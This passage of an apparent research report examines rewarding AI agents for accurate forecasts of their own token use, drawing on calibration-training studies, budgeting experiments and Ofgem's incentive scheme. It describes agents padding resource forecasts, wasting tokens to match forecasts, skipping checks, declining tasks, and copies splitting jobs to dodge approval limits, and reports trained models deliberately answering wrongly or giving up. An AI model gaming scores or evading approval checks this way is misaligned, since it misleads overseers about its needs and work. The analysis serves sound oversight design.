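The average penalty is slow to reveal padding because it barely changes near the honest forecast, and a few runs with very high token use make it very noisy. Computing the loss on log token use reduces the number of tasks needed from 1,300 to about 700. Counting overruns is faster and works for any mix of tasks, but an agent that can't predict its own needs can still fake the right count. An approver therefore needs the count to detect padding and the score to discourage faking the count.

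These figures assume that each task provides independent evidence. If tasks come in batches of ten from the same codebase, and overruns within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the approver needs about 123 tasks instead of 44, or 2.8 times as many. Witkowski and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which every event is a copy of the first. More events then add no information, and no method can reliably identify the best forecaster.

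A track record can also miss rare runs that use far more resources than usual. If one task in a hundred uses fifty times the normal amount, 64% of 44-task records won't contain such a task. A good record of that length justifies some trust in the agent's 80% quantiles but very little in its estimates of the worst case.

### New versions and copies

A record is useful only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues assume this when they apply their method to hiring forecasters, and they consider it well established for people. No study seems to have tested it for new versions of an AI agent. The run-time estimates in the LessWrong post are a reason for caution. GPT-5.5 made similar guesses to Claude Opus 4.8 but worked much faster, and its forecasts were four or five times too high. An approver that switched from Claude to GPT-5.5 and kept Claude's record would have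 trusted those forecasts.

The approver could still use the old record as a starting point. If it counts the old record as ten tasks, the new version's results make up 81% of the total after the new version has completed 44 tasks. The approver may need to do the same when the agent's tools or instructions change, since such changes can affect token use even if the model stays the same.

Copies of the same version should forecast equally well on similar tasks, so the approver can pool their results. Testing each copy separately produces more false alarms. If ten honest copies each take the 44-task test and their results are independent, there is a 36% chance of flagging at least one. Pooling also prevents an agent from escaping a bad record by starting a new copy.

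The copies should share one limit too. Otherwise, ten copies with a limit of 2 million tokens each could split a 20-million-token job into ten requests, none of which would trigger a review.

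## Adding a forecast score to a task reward

An approval limit rewards an agent for good forecasts only indirectly. A developer who trains the agent can instead put the forecast score into the reward itself, alongside the reward for the task. Let V be the value of the finished work, c the use charge per unit of resource and w the weight on the forecast score S. An agent that forecasts r and uses y units then earns

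V − c × y + w × S(r, y).

An agent that maximizes this sum will produce a worse result or use more tokens if doing so raises its forecast score by enough. How often that happens depends on w and the form of S.

### The price of predictability

In the earlier choice between two methods that work equally well, the usual method A needs 2 or 6 units of 100,000 tokens with equal chance, and the rigid method B always needs 5. Under the quadratic score, an agent that forecasts the mean has an average loss equal to the variance, which is 4 for A and 0 for B. Its expected reward is V − 4c − 4w with A and V − 5c with B. If the use charge c is 1 point per unit, A is better when the score's weight w is below 0.25. Above that weight, the agent picks B and uses an extra 100,000 tokens per task on average.

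A weight that suits small tasks can be far too high for large ones, because variance grows with the square of a task's size. On the refactoring job, where the usual method averages 1.28 million tokens, a weight w of 0.25 would lead an agent to prefer a rigid method that always takes 3.1 million.

The score that Bacon and colleagues used in their simulations avoids this problem because, as in the earlier example, an honest agent's expected score depends only on its mean cost μ. In the notation used here, it adds a credit of w × y² to the quadratic score. The mean of y² is μ² plus the variance, so the credit returns exactly what the quadratic score took away for unpredictability. An honest agent then expects

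V − cμ + wμ².

With c at 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Forecast score | Expected reward from A | Expected reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | V − 4.00 | V − 5.00 |
| Quadratic, w = 0.05 | V − 4.20 | V − 5.00 |
| Quadratic, w = 0.25 | V − 5.00 | V − 5.00 |
| Quadratic, w = 0.50 | V − 6.00 | V − 5.00 |
| Quadratic with credit, w = 0.05 | V − 3.20 | V − 3.75 |

The drawback is that w has to stay small. If it exceeds c/(2M), where M is the most that any task can use, the agent can gain by wasting tokens. With M at 10 units, the limit is 0.05. At that limit, missing the mean by 2 units loses the agent only 0.2 points, while the average charge for use is 4 points. An agent that values each unit of budget at 0.1 points would pad its forecast by one unit. The approver can raise w further only by raising c in proportion.

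Even with the credit, the agent gains by learning in advance how much the fix will use. If reading the code reveals whether the bug needs 2 or 6 units, the agent can forecast either case exactly. With w = 0.05, it would use up to about 34,000 tokens to find out, even if the reading didn't shorten the fix. That seems a reasonable amount to use for a better forecast, and the agent has no reason to choose a worse method to get it.

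### Skipping useful work

A high use charge has its own cost. Suppose the agent has a working fix and can run further checks, each of which uses one unit. The first check adds 3 points to the value of the work, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. If a unit of tokens really costs the company 0.5 points, three checks are worth running. An agent that sees all of this value in its reward runs a check whenever the check adds more than the charge:

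| Use charge per unit (points) | Checks run | Value added, minus real token cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the charge needed to stop waste on the task that needs 2 or 6 units when the quadratic score has a weight of 1. An approver who chose that weight first and then raised the charge to match would get no checks. It is better to set the charge at the real cost of tokens and lower the weight until waste no longer raises the total reward. For this task, a charge of 0.5 requires a weight of at most 0.125.

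Even a charge equal to the real cost is too high if the reward omits part of the work's value. For example, an automated test suite may not detect that a check caught a rare bug. If the reward includes only half the value of each check, the agent runs two checks instead of three at a charge of 0.5. The approver would need to charge less than the tokens cost or measure quality better.

The quadratic score also makes the agent's incentive to check its work depend on how much it has already used. Suppose c is 1, w is 0.25 and the agent has forecast 4 units. If it has used 2 units on an easy task, a check that uses one more unit brings the total closer to the forecast, so it lowers the reward by only 0.25 points. If it has used 6 units on a hard task, the same check lowers the reward by 2.25 points. The agent therefore has more reason to skip checks on hard tasks, where mistakes are probably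 more likely. With the credit for y², a check changes the reward by the same amount however much the agent has already used.

### Turning tasks down

An agent may also be able to decline a task or give up immediately. If it then forecasts zero and uses nothing, it gets a perfect forecast score and a reward of zero. It therefore attempts a task only if V exceeds the use charge plus the forecast penalty. With c at 1 and the quadratic score at a w of 0.25, the refactoring job has to be worth about 32 points before the agent will attempt it. The agent would turn the job down if it were worth 20 points, even though the charge for its tokens is only 13.

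Subtracting a reference forecast's penalty from the agent's, as an approver might do for a track record, removes this reason to decline, because an honest forecast of the mean then has an expected score of at least zero. But an agent that forecasts above the reference can now gain by wasting tokens, unless c is at least 2w times the gap between the two forecasts.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

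The best evidence on combined rewards comes from a different kind of forecast. Damani and colleagues trained language models to answer questions and to state a probability q that the answer was right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right,

−q² if it is wrong.

They prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. The one-point reward doesn't depend on q, so the Brier penalty alone determines the best q, which is the true probability p. An honest model then expects

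p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model never gains by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. An obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero always earns zero points, whatever the weight. With a Brier penalty of weight k, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which can fall below zero if k is greater than 1. The logarithmic score, which charges −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But its penalties have no upper limit, so Damani and colleagues show that no finite reward for correctness is always enough to offset them. The expected rewards for an honest attempt are:

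| Chance of being right | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Wherever the entry is negative, the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, though it could also give an invalid answer. With the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration.

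Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for facts that the model has to combine from several passages. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

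| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The improvement in calibration only partly carried over to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone.

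Estimating confidence also used tokens. RLCR answers on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after training on correctness alone, mostly because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09. A penalty on token use would push a model toward skipping the analysis.

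Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in *RL-ARC*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with a reward for correctness alone. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. Their own method, which also scores the model's confidence in its reasoning, recovered much of the loss. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which a model with limited capacity and training may not reach.

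### When models learned to give up

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate wrong answers in more realistic training. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and work out which pairs never reward a model for lowering its accuracy. The Brier penalty meets this condition only if its weight is at most 1. At a weight of 2, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. For the logarithmic score at a weight of 1, the threshold is about 65%.

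They then trained three small models. For Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on their modified version of HotpotQA depended on how many relevant passages were missing:

| Reward | None missing | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
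| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the Brier penalty at a weight of 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on questions that came with every relevant passage and by more than half on those that came with none. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues point out that giving up on some questions like this could be hard to notice, because overall accuracy might still rise if the model improved enough on others. The logarithmic score did no visible harm at the lower weight because the setup didn't allow confidence below about 0.5%, which limited the penalty.

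The theory didn't predict how severe the problem would be in each case. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, both the Brier penalty at a weight of 2 and the logarithmic score at a weight of 1 drove the same model's accuracy to almost zero. On an easier set, the Brier penalty at a weight of 2 had almost no effect. Gemma 4, another small model, lost accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with the Brier penalty at a weight of 2 (29.8% against 39.8%) but not with the logarithmic score, although the logarithmic score should create a stronger incentive to sacrifice accuracy. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

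The results were much more consistent when the forecast score was the whole reward. In both studies, models trained on the Brier score alone ended with accuracy near zero. Damani and colleagues' model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. An agent rewarded only for accurately forecasting its resource use could similarly forecast zero and do nothing.

Even the safe weight gives a model little reason to attempt a hard question, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 points on average. This may explain why training with the Brier penalty at a weight of 1 barely changed how often Qwen 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, declined to answer questions with both relevant passages missing. The rate was about 27% before training and 25% after. Training on correctness alone cut it to 6%.

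That weak incentive matters more when the reward also deducts points for token use. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, the Brier penalty is scaled up to match, and each attempt loses 1 point for the tokens it uses. Without the Brier penalty, a model tries whenever its chance of success, p, is above 10%. With the penalty, its expected reward is 10p² − 1, so it tries only when p is above 32%. The guarantee that RLCR never discourages correct answers therefore doesn't hold when attempts lose points for token use. Reducing the Brier penalty's weight to 0.1 would lower the threshold to 11%.

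Sometimes an approver wants an agent to decline tasks that are probably hopeless. Tan and colleagues show how to shift the rewards for right and wrong answers so that giving up gives the agent a higher expected reward when its chance of success is below a chosen threshold, and honest effort does when it is above. A developer can then choose the threshold instead of getting one as a side effect of the score.

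### From confidence to cost

RLCR scores a model's confidence that its answer is right, not its forecast of how many tokens the answer will use. Its guarantee depends on the fact that the mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance, so an answer with probability p of being right has variance p(1 − p). A model can make its result more predictable by choosing a worse answer, but with the Brier penalty at a weight of 1, it loses at least as much correctness reward as it gains from the smaller penalty. The mean of token use does not determine its variance. Method B removes all the variance of method A by using one more unit on average, and another method might do so with only a tenth of a unit more. No positive weight on the plain quadratic score is therefore safe for every choice of method. Adding the credit for y² fixes this, because the expected score of an honest forecast then depends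 only on the mean, as it does for yes-or-no outcomes.

A forecast of token use may also need more than one number. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own scored confidence. This is closer than the original RLCR to a forecast of several possible token counts.

Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both changed the standard training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the spread among them. Tan and colleagues removed this division because it biases a model's stated confidence. A developer training an agent to forecast its own resource needs should check for the same problem, since rescaling can make a proper score improper.

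The choice of proper score can also affect which way a partly trained model errs. Tan and colleagues tried several rewards that all favor honest confidence but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The models generally leaned toward whichever error was penalized less. If the same happens with forecasts of resource use, the score that depends on the ratio of actual use to forecast would lead agents to forecast too high, because forecasting half the true mean adds 0.31 to the expected penalty, while forecasting double adds 0.19.

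A developer might apply the forecast score to only part of what the agent writes. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained on correctness and used the Brier score to train only its confidence statement and the analysis behind it. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA, and calibration error fell to 0.08. For a coding agent, a developer could use the forecast score to train the forecast, and the task reward and penalty for resource use to train the work. This would remove the direct reward for wasting tokens to match a forecast. But Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence after answering, whereas an agent forecasts its resource needs before starting and can see the forecast while it works. Training could therefore still favor forecasts that steer the agent toward a predictable method.

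## Laboratory experiments on paying people for accurate budgets

Experiments that pay for accurate budgets have mostly used people, and accounting researchers have run them since the 1980s. In a typical study, students set their own output target for a simple, repetitive job, then earn money based on both the target and their actual output. A student pads the budget by setting a target below the output they expect, which accountants call budgetary slack, whereas an agent pads by forecasting more tokens than it needs.

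### How much truth-inducing pay reduced padding

Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, compared two pay formulas in an experiment with 104 accounting students. The students translated two-digit numbers into letters using a code in which 65 stands for A and 90 for Z, and six correct letters counted as one unit of output. After two practice rounds, each student completed five rounds, setting a target and then working for three minutes in each. The researchers instructed students to set the target at the output they expected, but left them free to choose another.

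A random half of the students earned ordinary pay of $1.35 per round plus 5 cents for each unit above the target. The other half worked under a version of Weitzman's formula. They earned 10 cents for each unit in the target, plus 5 cents for each unit above it or minus 15 cents for each unit short of it. This comes to 10 cents for every unit produced, minus 5 cents for every unit by which the target missed in either direction. The best target is therefore the student's median output. For a student who produces 15 units, roughly the average by the last round, the pay is:

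| Target (units) | Ordinary pay | Truth-inducing pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| 9 | $1.65 | $1.20 |
| 15 | $1.35 | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.35 | $1.25 |

The researchers measured padding in the last round as the gap between a student's target and their average output in the previous two rounds, as a percentage of that average. Padding averaged 41% with ordinary pay and 4% with truth-inducing pay.

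That is a large effect, but the experiment's conditions made it easy for the truth-inducing formula to work. The target affected only the student's pay, so the formula did not have to outweigh the value of a larger budget, as a score for an AI agent would. The work was also very predictable, so a student who could count on producing 15 units was sure to lose 25 cents by setting a target of 10. On the refactoring job, where token use is much harder to predict, a forecast 36% too high raises the agent's expected penalty by only 12%.

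### When the manager can see the padding

Truth-inducing pay should matter most when the worker knows something the manager doesn't. *Participative Budgeting* (Chow, Cooper and Waller, 1988) tested both pay schemes with and without this private information. When only the workers knew how much they could produce, they padded their budgets significantly less under truth-inducing pay. When the manager knew it too, padding was similar under both schemes. An approver who can already predict a task's token use well may likewise gain little from scoring the agent's forecast.

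Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, examined the 52 students on ordinary pay whose results Hobson and colleagues later reused. An experimenter played the manager and saw different amounts of information about different students. Afterward, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had cared whether the manager found their targets appropriate, and how far they agreed that a target well below their forecast would have been unethical:

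| What the manager saw | Padding in last round | Concern for manager's opinion | Belief that padding is unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Target only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Nothing | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically significant, so the lower padding among students who showed the manager less may be due to chance. Students whose figures stayed private cared less about the manager's opinion, but their ethical views were much the same as other students'. Even in that group, the average student set a target well above zero, although a target of zero would have earned the most money.

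Setting a minimum target based on past performance can also limit padding. In a 1991 experiment by Chow, Cooper and Haddad, which Stevens reviews, this reduced padding as effectively as truth-inducing pay did. An approver could similarly cap an agent's forecast based on past runs. But the early experiments lasted only one to three rounds, which left little time for a ratchet effect to develop.

### Risk aversion

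A risk-averse worker has a reason to pad even under truth-inducing pay. Suppose a student under Hobson and colleagues' formula is equally likely to produce 10, 15 or 20 units:

| Target (units) | Pay for 10 units | Pay for 15 units | Pay for 20 units | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (honest) | $0.75 | $1.50 | $1.75 | $1.33 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $1.25 |

The lower target costs the student 8 cents on average but raises the worst result by 25 cents, so a cautious student might choose it.

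Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, tested how risk attitudes changed the effect of the pay formula. According to Stevens, switching from ordinary to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced padding only among risk-neutral participants. Young found in 1985 that risk aversion was an important cause of padding. In Stevens's own data, a personality test of risk-taking had almost no correlation with padding (0.05). This is consistent with the earlier results because Stevens chose a predictable task to keep risk from mattering. Also, under ordinary pay, students earned the most by setting a target of zero, however much they produced.

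Waller's participants also padded less than Stevens's under ordinary pay. They set targets at about 80% of their estimated output, although a target of zero would again have paid best. Stevens suggests that people in the early studies may have padded less because experimenters or other participants counted their output, or because they had too few rounds to understand the incentives.

### Honesty that nobody pays for

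In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) studied cost reports, which are closer to an agent's request for tokens. Participants could earn more by overstating their costs. According to Hobson and colleagues, participants gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and they didn't lie more when lying paid better. The model of padding in this report's second section predicts the opposite, because it assumes that an agent cares only about its score and its budget.

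Hobson and colleagues found that, among the students on ordinary pay, the quarter who thought padding most unethical padded their budgets by 5.6%, nearly as little as the students on truth-inducing pay. The quarter who objected least padded theirs by 61.8%. The students gave these opinions after the last round, so some may have adjusted their views to fit what they had done.

Honesty also depends on how people see the situation. In a 2008 experiment by Rankin and others, the manager could reject a budget, and asking workers to state their costs as a fact did not reduce padding. Hobson and colleagues point out that nobody had asked those workers for a truthful budget and that the budget openly divided money between the two sides, so the workers may have treated it as a negotiation. An approver who often rejects requests could create a similar situation.

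Truth-inducing pay may weaken the view that padding is wrong. Of the students who worked under it, 35% agreed that setting a target well below their forecast would have been unethical, compared with 65% of those on ordinary pay. Hobson and colleagues think padding becomes a moral question when a person's pay conflicts with honesty. If so, people used to truth-inducing pay might pad more once it ends, but the experiment didn't test this.

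### Effects on output

The effect on output is harder to judge. Chow, Cooper and Waller found that the pay scheme's effect on performance depended on whether workers had private information. The schemes also differ in how much they pay for extra work. In Hobson and colleagues' experiment, a student who was below target gained 15 cents from another unit under truth-inducing pay and nothing under ordinary pay. Higher output under truth-inducing pay might therefore come from the larger reward for working and have little to do with the reward for accuracy.

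*Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation* (2002) reports an experiment in which padding disappeared, and effort and performance rose, when managers used workers' budgets both to allocate resources and to evaluate performance. An approver who uses an agent's token forecasts for both purposes may not get the same result, because a worker who pads by setting a low output target probably risks getting fewer resources, while an agent that pads its forecast stands to get more. The approver could create a similar trade-off by asking the agent to promise more work in return for more tokens, such as fixing three bugs instead of one.

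### When explaining the score makes reports worse

The budgeting experiments compare pay designed to encourage honest budgets with a formula that rewards padding. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tests whether people report more honestly when they know exactly how a proper score rewards them. As in the lottery for approval limits described earlier, the score determined people's chances of winning a fixed prize, so their attitudes to risk shouldn't matter.

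In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the students learned the probability that it was red. Their first task was simply to report that probability. If a student reported q, the chance of winning $8 was

1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red,

1 − q² if it was blue.

The researchers told everyone that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 students also saw their exact chances for each possible report. Another group got the same details and a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third saw no figures. Danz and colleagues counted every report that differed from the stated probability as false:

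| What students saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% | Reports shifted toward 50% when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Knowing the details almost doubled the share of false reports. Another group started without figures but learned its chances of winning after each round. Its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

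The chances of winning help explain why students shifted their reports toward 50%. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. The student seems to give up 5 percentage points to gain 15, but blue is only a quarter as likely as red. The overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, which loses the student 8 cents on average. Risk attitudes did not predict who made false reports. The calculator helped only partly, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances, but others may have wanted a better result in the unlikely case even when they could see the overall chance.

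This distortion can hide real differences between forecasters. Danz and colleagues also repeated an earlier study in which men and women predicted how they would rank in an arithmetic contest. When participants didn't see the details of how their predictions were scored, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study. When they did, the difference disappeared from their reports. An approver comparing two agents could likewise miss a real difference if the scoring rule pushed both forecasts toward a safe middle value.

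The problem also occurs with another common method. In conference slides titled *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports that explaining that method's incentives increased false reports because participants misunderstood them. Participants spent the same amount of time on the tasks whether or not the incentives were explained. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed many such experiments and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. But they also cite earlier studies in which people gave better reports when paid by a proper score than when paid by an improper one or not paid at all. It may therefore work best to use a proper score and tell people only that honesty is their best strategy.

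### Testing the same traits in AI agents

A trained model may or may not be risk-averse, misunderstand its score or care about honesty. It may have learned some of these tendencies from human writing, and further training may have changed them, so a developer would have to test for each.

To test for risk aversion, the developer could have the agent make forecasts for the same tasks twice, scored once in points and once as a chance of winning a fixed reward. A risk-neutral agent should give the same forecasts both times, while a risk-averse one should change them. Training that maximizes average reward should push an agent toward risk neutrality, but perhaps only on tasks similar to those in training.

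With little change, a developer could use Danz and colleagues' experiment to test whether an agent misunderstands the scoring rule. The developer could give the agent the exact probabilities of a task's possible token counts and ask for the 80% quantile, so that there is a single right answer. The developer would include the full pinball formula in some prompts, state only that an honest forecast has the best expected score in others, and not mention a score in the rest. If the formula led to more wrong answers, the developer could leave it out of the prompt and still use it in training. An agent can learn from a score without understanding the formula, but it may learn slowly where a small misreport barely changes the reward.

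To test honesty, the developer could keep the scoring rule fixed and raise the value of spare budget, telling the agent each time what it stands to gain. An agent that cares only about its score and budget should pad more as the value rises, while one that behaves like Evans and colleagues' participants should not. The developer should repeat the test after any training that rewards finishing tasks, because an initially honest agent might learn that padding helps. Stevens saw more students in the group whose figures stayed private choose the maximum padding as the experiment went on, even though they had only five rounds of practice.

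## Organisations that rewarded accurate forecasts

In a real organisation, a target affects budgets and later targets, whereas in a budgeting experiment it affects little besides a student's pay. The people who forecast a cost in an organisation also usually control the work. IBM, the Soviet Union and Britain's energy regulator all tied rewards to such forecasts. Shared supercomputers also give users a reason to forecast run times accurately, and researchers there tested how users forecast when they no longer had a reason to pad their estimates.

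### IBM's Blue Sheets

In 2009, IBM began scoring predictions of effort on its internal software projects. For each task, a form called a Blue Sheet recorded how much effort the manager expected and how long the task took. IBM used the forms to score managers and workers, and gave recognition to the top scorers.

This system led Bacon and colleagues, two of whom worked at IBM, to develop their theory. They found that its scores had none of the four properties they wanted, which included encouraging best effort and preventing gains from collusion. The data also showed some evidence of collusion between workers and managers. But staff had reported much of the data themselves, so Bacon and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about the effects of the missing properties.

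Self-reporting also makes collusion easier, because a worker can finish early and write down the forecast number instead of working slowly to match it.

The system also assessed the quality of the finished work and how much existing software the worker had reused, because IBM wanted to encourage reusable components. If completion times moved closer to predictions, the cause might have been more reuse rather than better forecasting.

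Bacon and colleagues planned to pilot a new scoring system alongside the old one, compare scores and outcomes, and ask participants which they preferred. They also wanted to know whether scoring would lead teams to choose more predictable tasks. IBM does not seem to have published any results from the pilot.

### Soviet factory targets

The bonus formula Weitzman analyzed was Soviet policy in the early 1970s. Within a single year, it gave a factory a reason to set an honest target. But planners also chose the next year's starting target, so a factory that set an honest target could still suffer from the ratchet effect described earlier.

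Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's paper on that effect is theoretical, and so is Weitzman's. Neither compares targets with output before and after the reform, so they don't show whether the formula made targets more accurate or whether planners later used honest targets against the factories. Production figures alone might not answer these questions either, because a shortage of materials could make an honest target look too ambitious.

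### Ofgem's menu of rewards

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a similar formula for much larger sums. The companies that run the electricity and gas networks are monopolies, so Ofgem limits how much they can recover from customers. It sets each company's allowance several years in advance, and the company keeps part of what it doesn't spend. The companies know more about their costs than Ofgem does, and they have a reason to ask for too much.

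Ofgem used a scheme called the Information Quality Incentive in RIIO-1, a set of eight-year price controls. It estimated what an efficient company would spend, then compared the company's own forecast with that estimate. A company whose forecast was close to the estimate received a larger fixed payment and kept a larger share of any later savings, but also bore a larger share of any overspending.

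Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) includes the table of rewards for transmission networks, which carry electricity and gas over long distances. With the benchmark set at 100, part of it reads:

| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 105 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 115 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
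| 110 | −2.50 | −2.41 | −2.38 | −2.41 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.28 | −7.13 | −7.03 | −7.00 | −7.13 |

Suppose a company expects to spend 110. If it forecasts 110, it gets a fixed payment of 2.38 and bears 47.5% of the 10 points it spends above the benchmark, for a net loss of 2.38. If it forecasts 120, the fixed payment falls to 2.00 and its share to 45%, for a net loss of 2.50. A forecast of 100 also gives a net loss of 2.50. In every row, the best result is in the column where the forecast matches actual spending.

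With r as the forecast and y as actual spending, the whole table follows from one formula:

2.5 − 0.5(y − 100) + 0.00125(y − 100)² − 0.00125(r − y)².

The forecast appears only in the last term, so this is the quadratic score combined with a use charge. Each extra point of spending costs the company at least 0.4 points anywhere in Ofgem's table. In theory, the scheme therefore rewards an honest forecast of the mean and never rewards waste, as Bacon and colleagues wanted.

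But the penalty for a bad forecast is tiny. If the benchmark is £100 million, a company that expects to spend £110 million and forecasts £120 million loses £125,000. It can earn almost four times that amount by cutting its spending by £1 million.

Such a small penalty can work only if the forecast doesn't affect the benchmark. In the example, the company gains from padding its forecast by £10 million if doing so raises the benchmark by more than about £250,000. If each extra pound in the forecast raises the benchmark by 5p, the company does best to forecast about £10 million too much. The same problem arises with an agent whose budget rises with its forecast, except that here the forecast also shifts the standard used to judge it.

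None of the penalties in other sectors was large. A company whose forecast was 20 points too high lost 0.3 points in gas distribution, 0.5 in transmission and 1.0 in electricity distribution. In 2018, Ofgem considered a stronger version that would have made the loss 2.0 points.

The tables could also easily have led a manager who looked only at the allowance to conclude that padding paid. A company's official allowance was three-quarters Ofgem's benchmark and one-quarter the company's own forecast, so a higher forecast brought a higher allowance. But the fixed payment canceled this advantage exactly. Ofgem later showed that dropping the rule would have avoided confusion without changing any rewards.

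### What the networks forecast and spent

By 2018, more than halfway through the price controls for three of the four sectors, Ofgem had found that companies had forecast consistently higher spending than they now expected. The gap ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had approved the companies' plans early. Ofgem thought some of the gap might reflect efficiency savings and better service, but that companies might also have deliberately forecast too high.

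The final figures for electricity distribution, the local part of the network, show how hard it is to tell these apart. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2015 decision in *British Gas Trading Limited* gives five companies' forecasts relative to Ofgem's benchmark. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution Summary Annual Report* (2025) gives their spending from 2015 to 2023 relative to their allowances:

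| Company | Forecast relative to benchmark | Spending relative to allowance | Company's share of the difference | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity North West | +3.8% | −8.2% | 58% | +£129 million |
| SSEN | +7.1% | +2.7% | 56% | −£81 million |
| Northern Powergrid | +9.9% | 0.0% | 56% | −£1 million |
| SP Energy Networks | +13.0% | +3.2% | 54% | −£80 million |
| UK Power Networks | +13.4% | −10.2% | 53% | +£470 million |

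UK Power Networks and SP Energy Networks had almost identical forecasts relative to Ofgem's benchmark, but one spent 10.2% less than its allowance and the other 3.2% more. Electricity North West, whose forecast was closest to the benchmark, also spent far less than its allowance. A high forecast could mean that the company had padded it, that the company's costs really were high, or that the benchmark was too low.

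Together, the six companies, including one whose plan Ofgem had approved early, spent only 2.8% less than their total allowance, because larger underspends and overspends in different categories partly canceled out. They spent 26.9% less than their allowance on expanding the network to meet demand and 13.7% less on other investment, such as replacing old equipment. They spent 11.4% more on operating the network and 12.4% more on operational support.

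The companies told Ofgem that demand had grown more slowly than they expected, partly because customers were slow to adopt electric cars and heat pumps. They also said that they had postponed or canceled projects, found cheaper methods and been delayed by the COVID-19 pandemic. Any of these could plausibly make an honest forecast too high. Most also affected several companies at once, so the six records are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. And each company made only one forecast of its total spending for the eight years, which is far too little to distinguish padding from bad luck.

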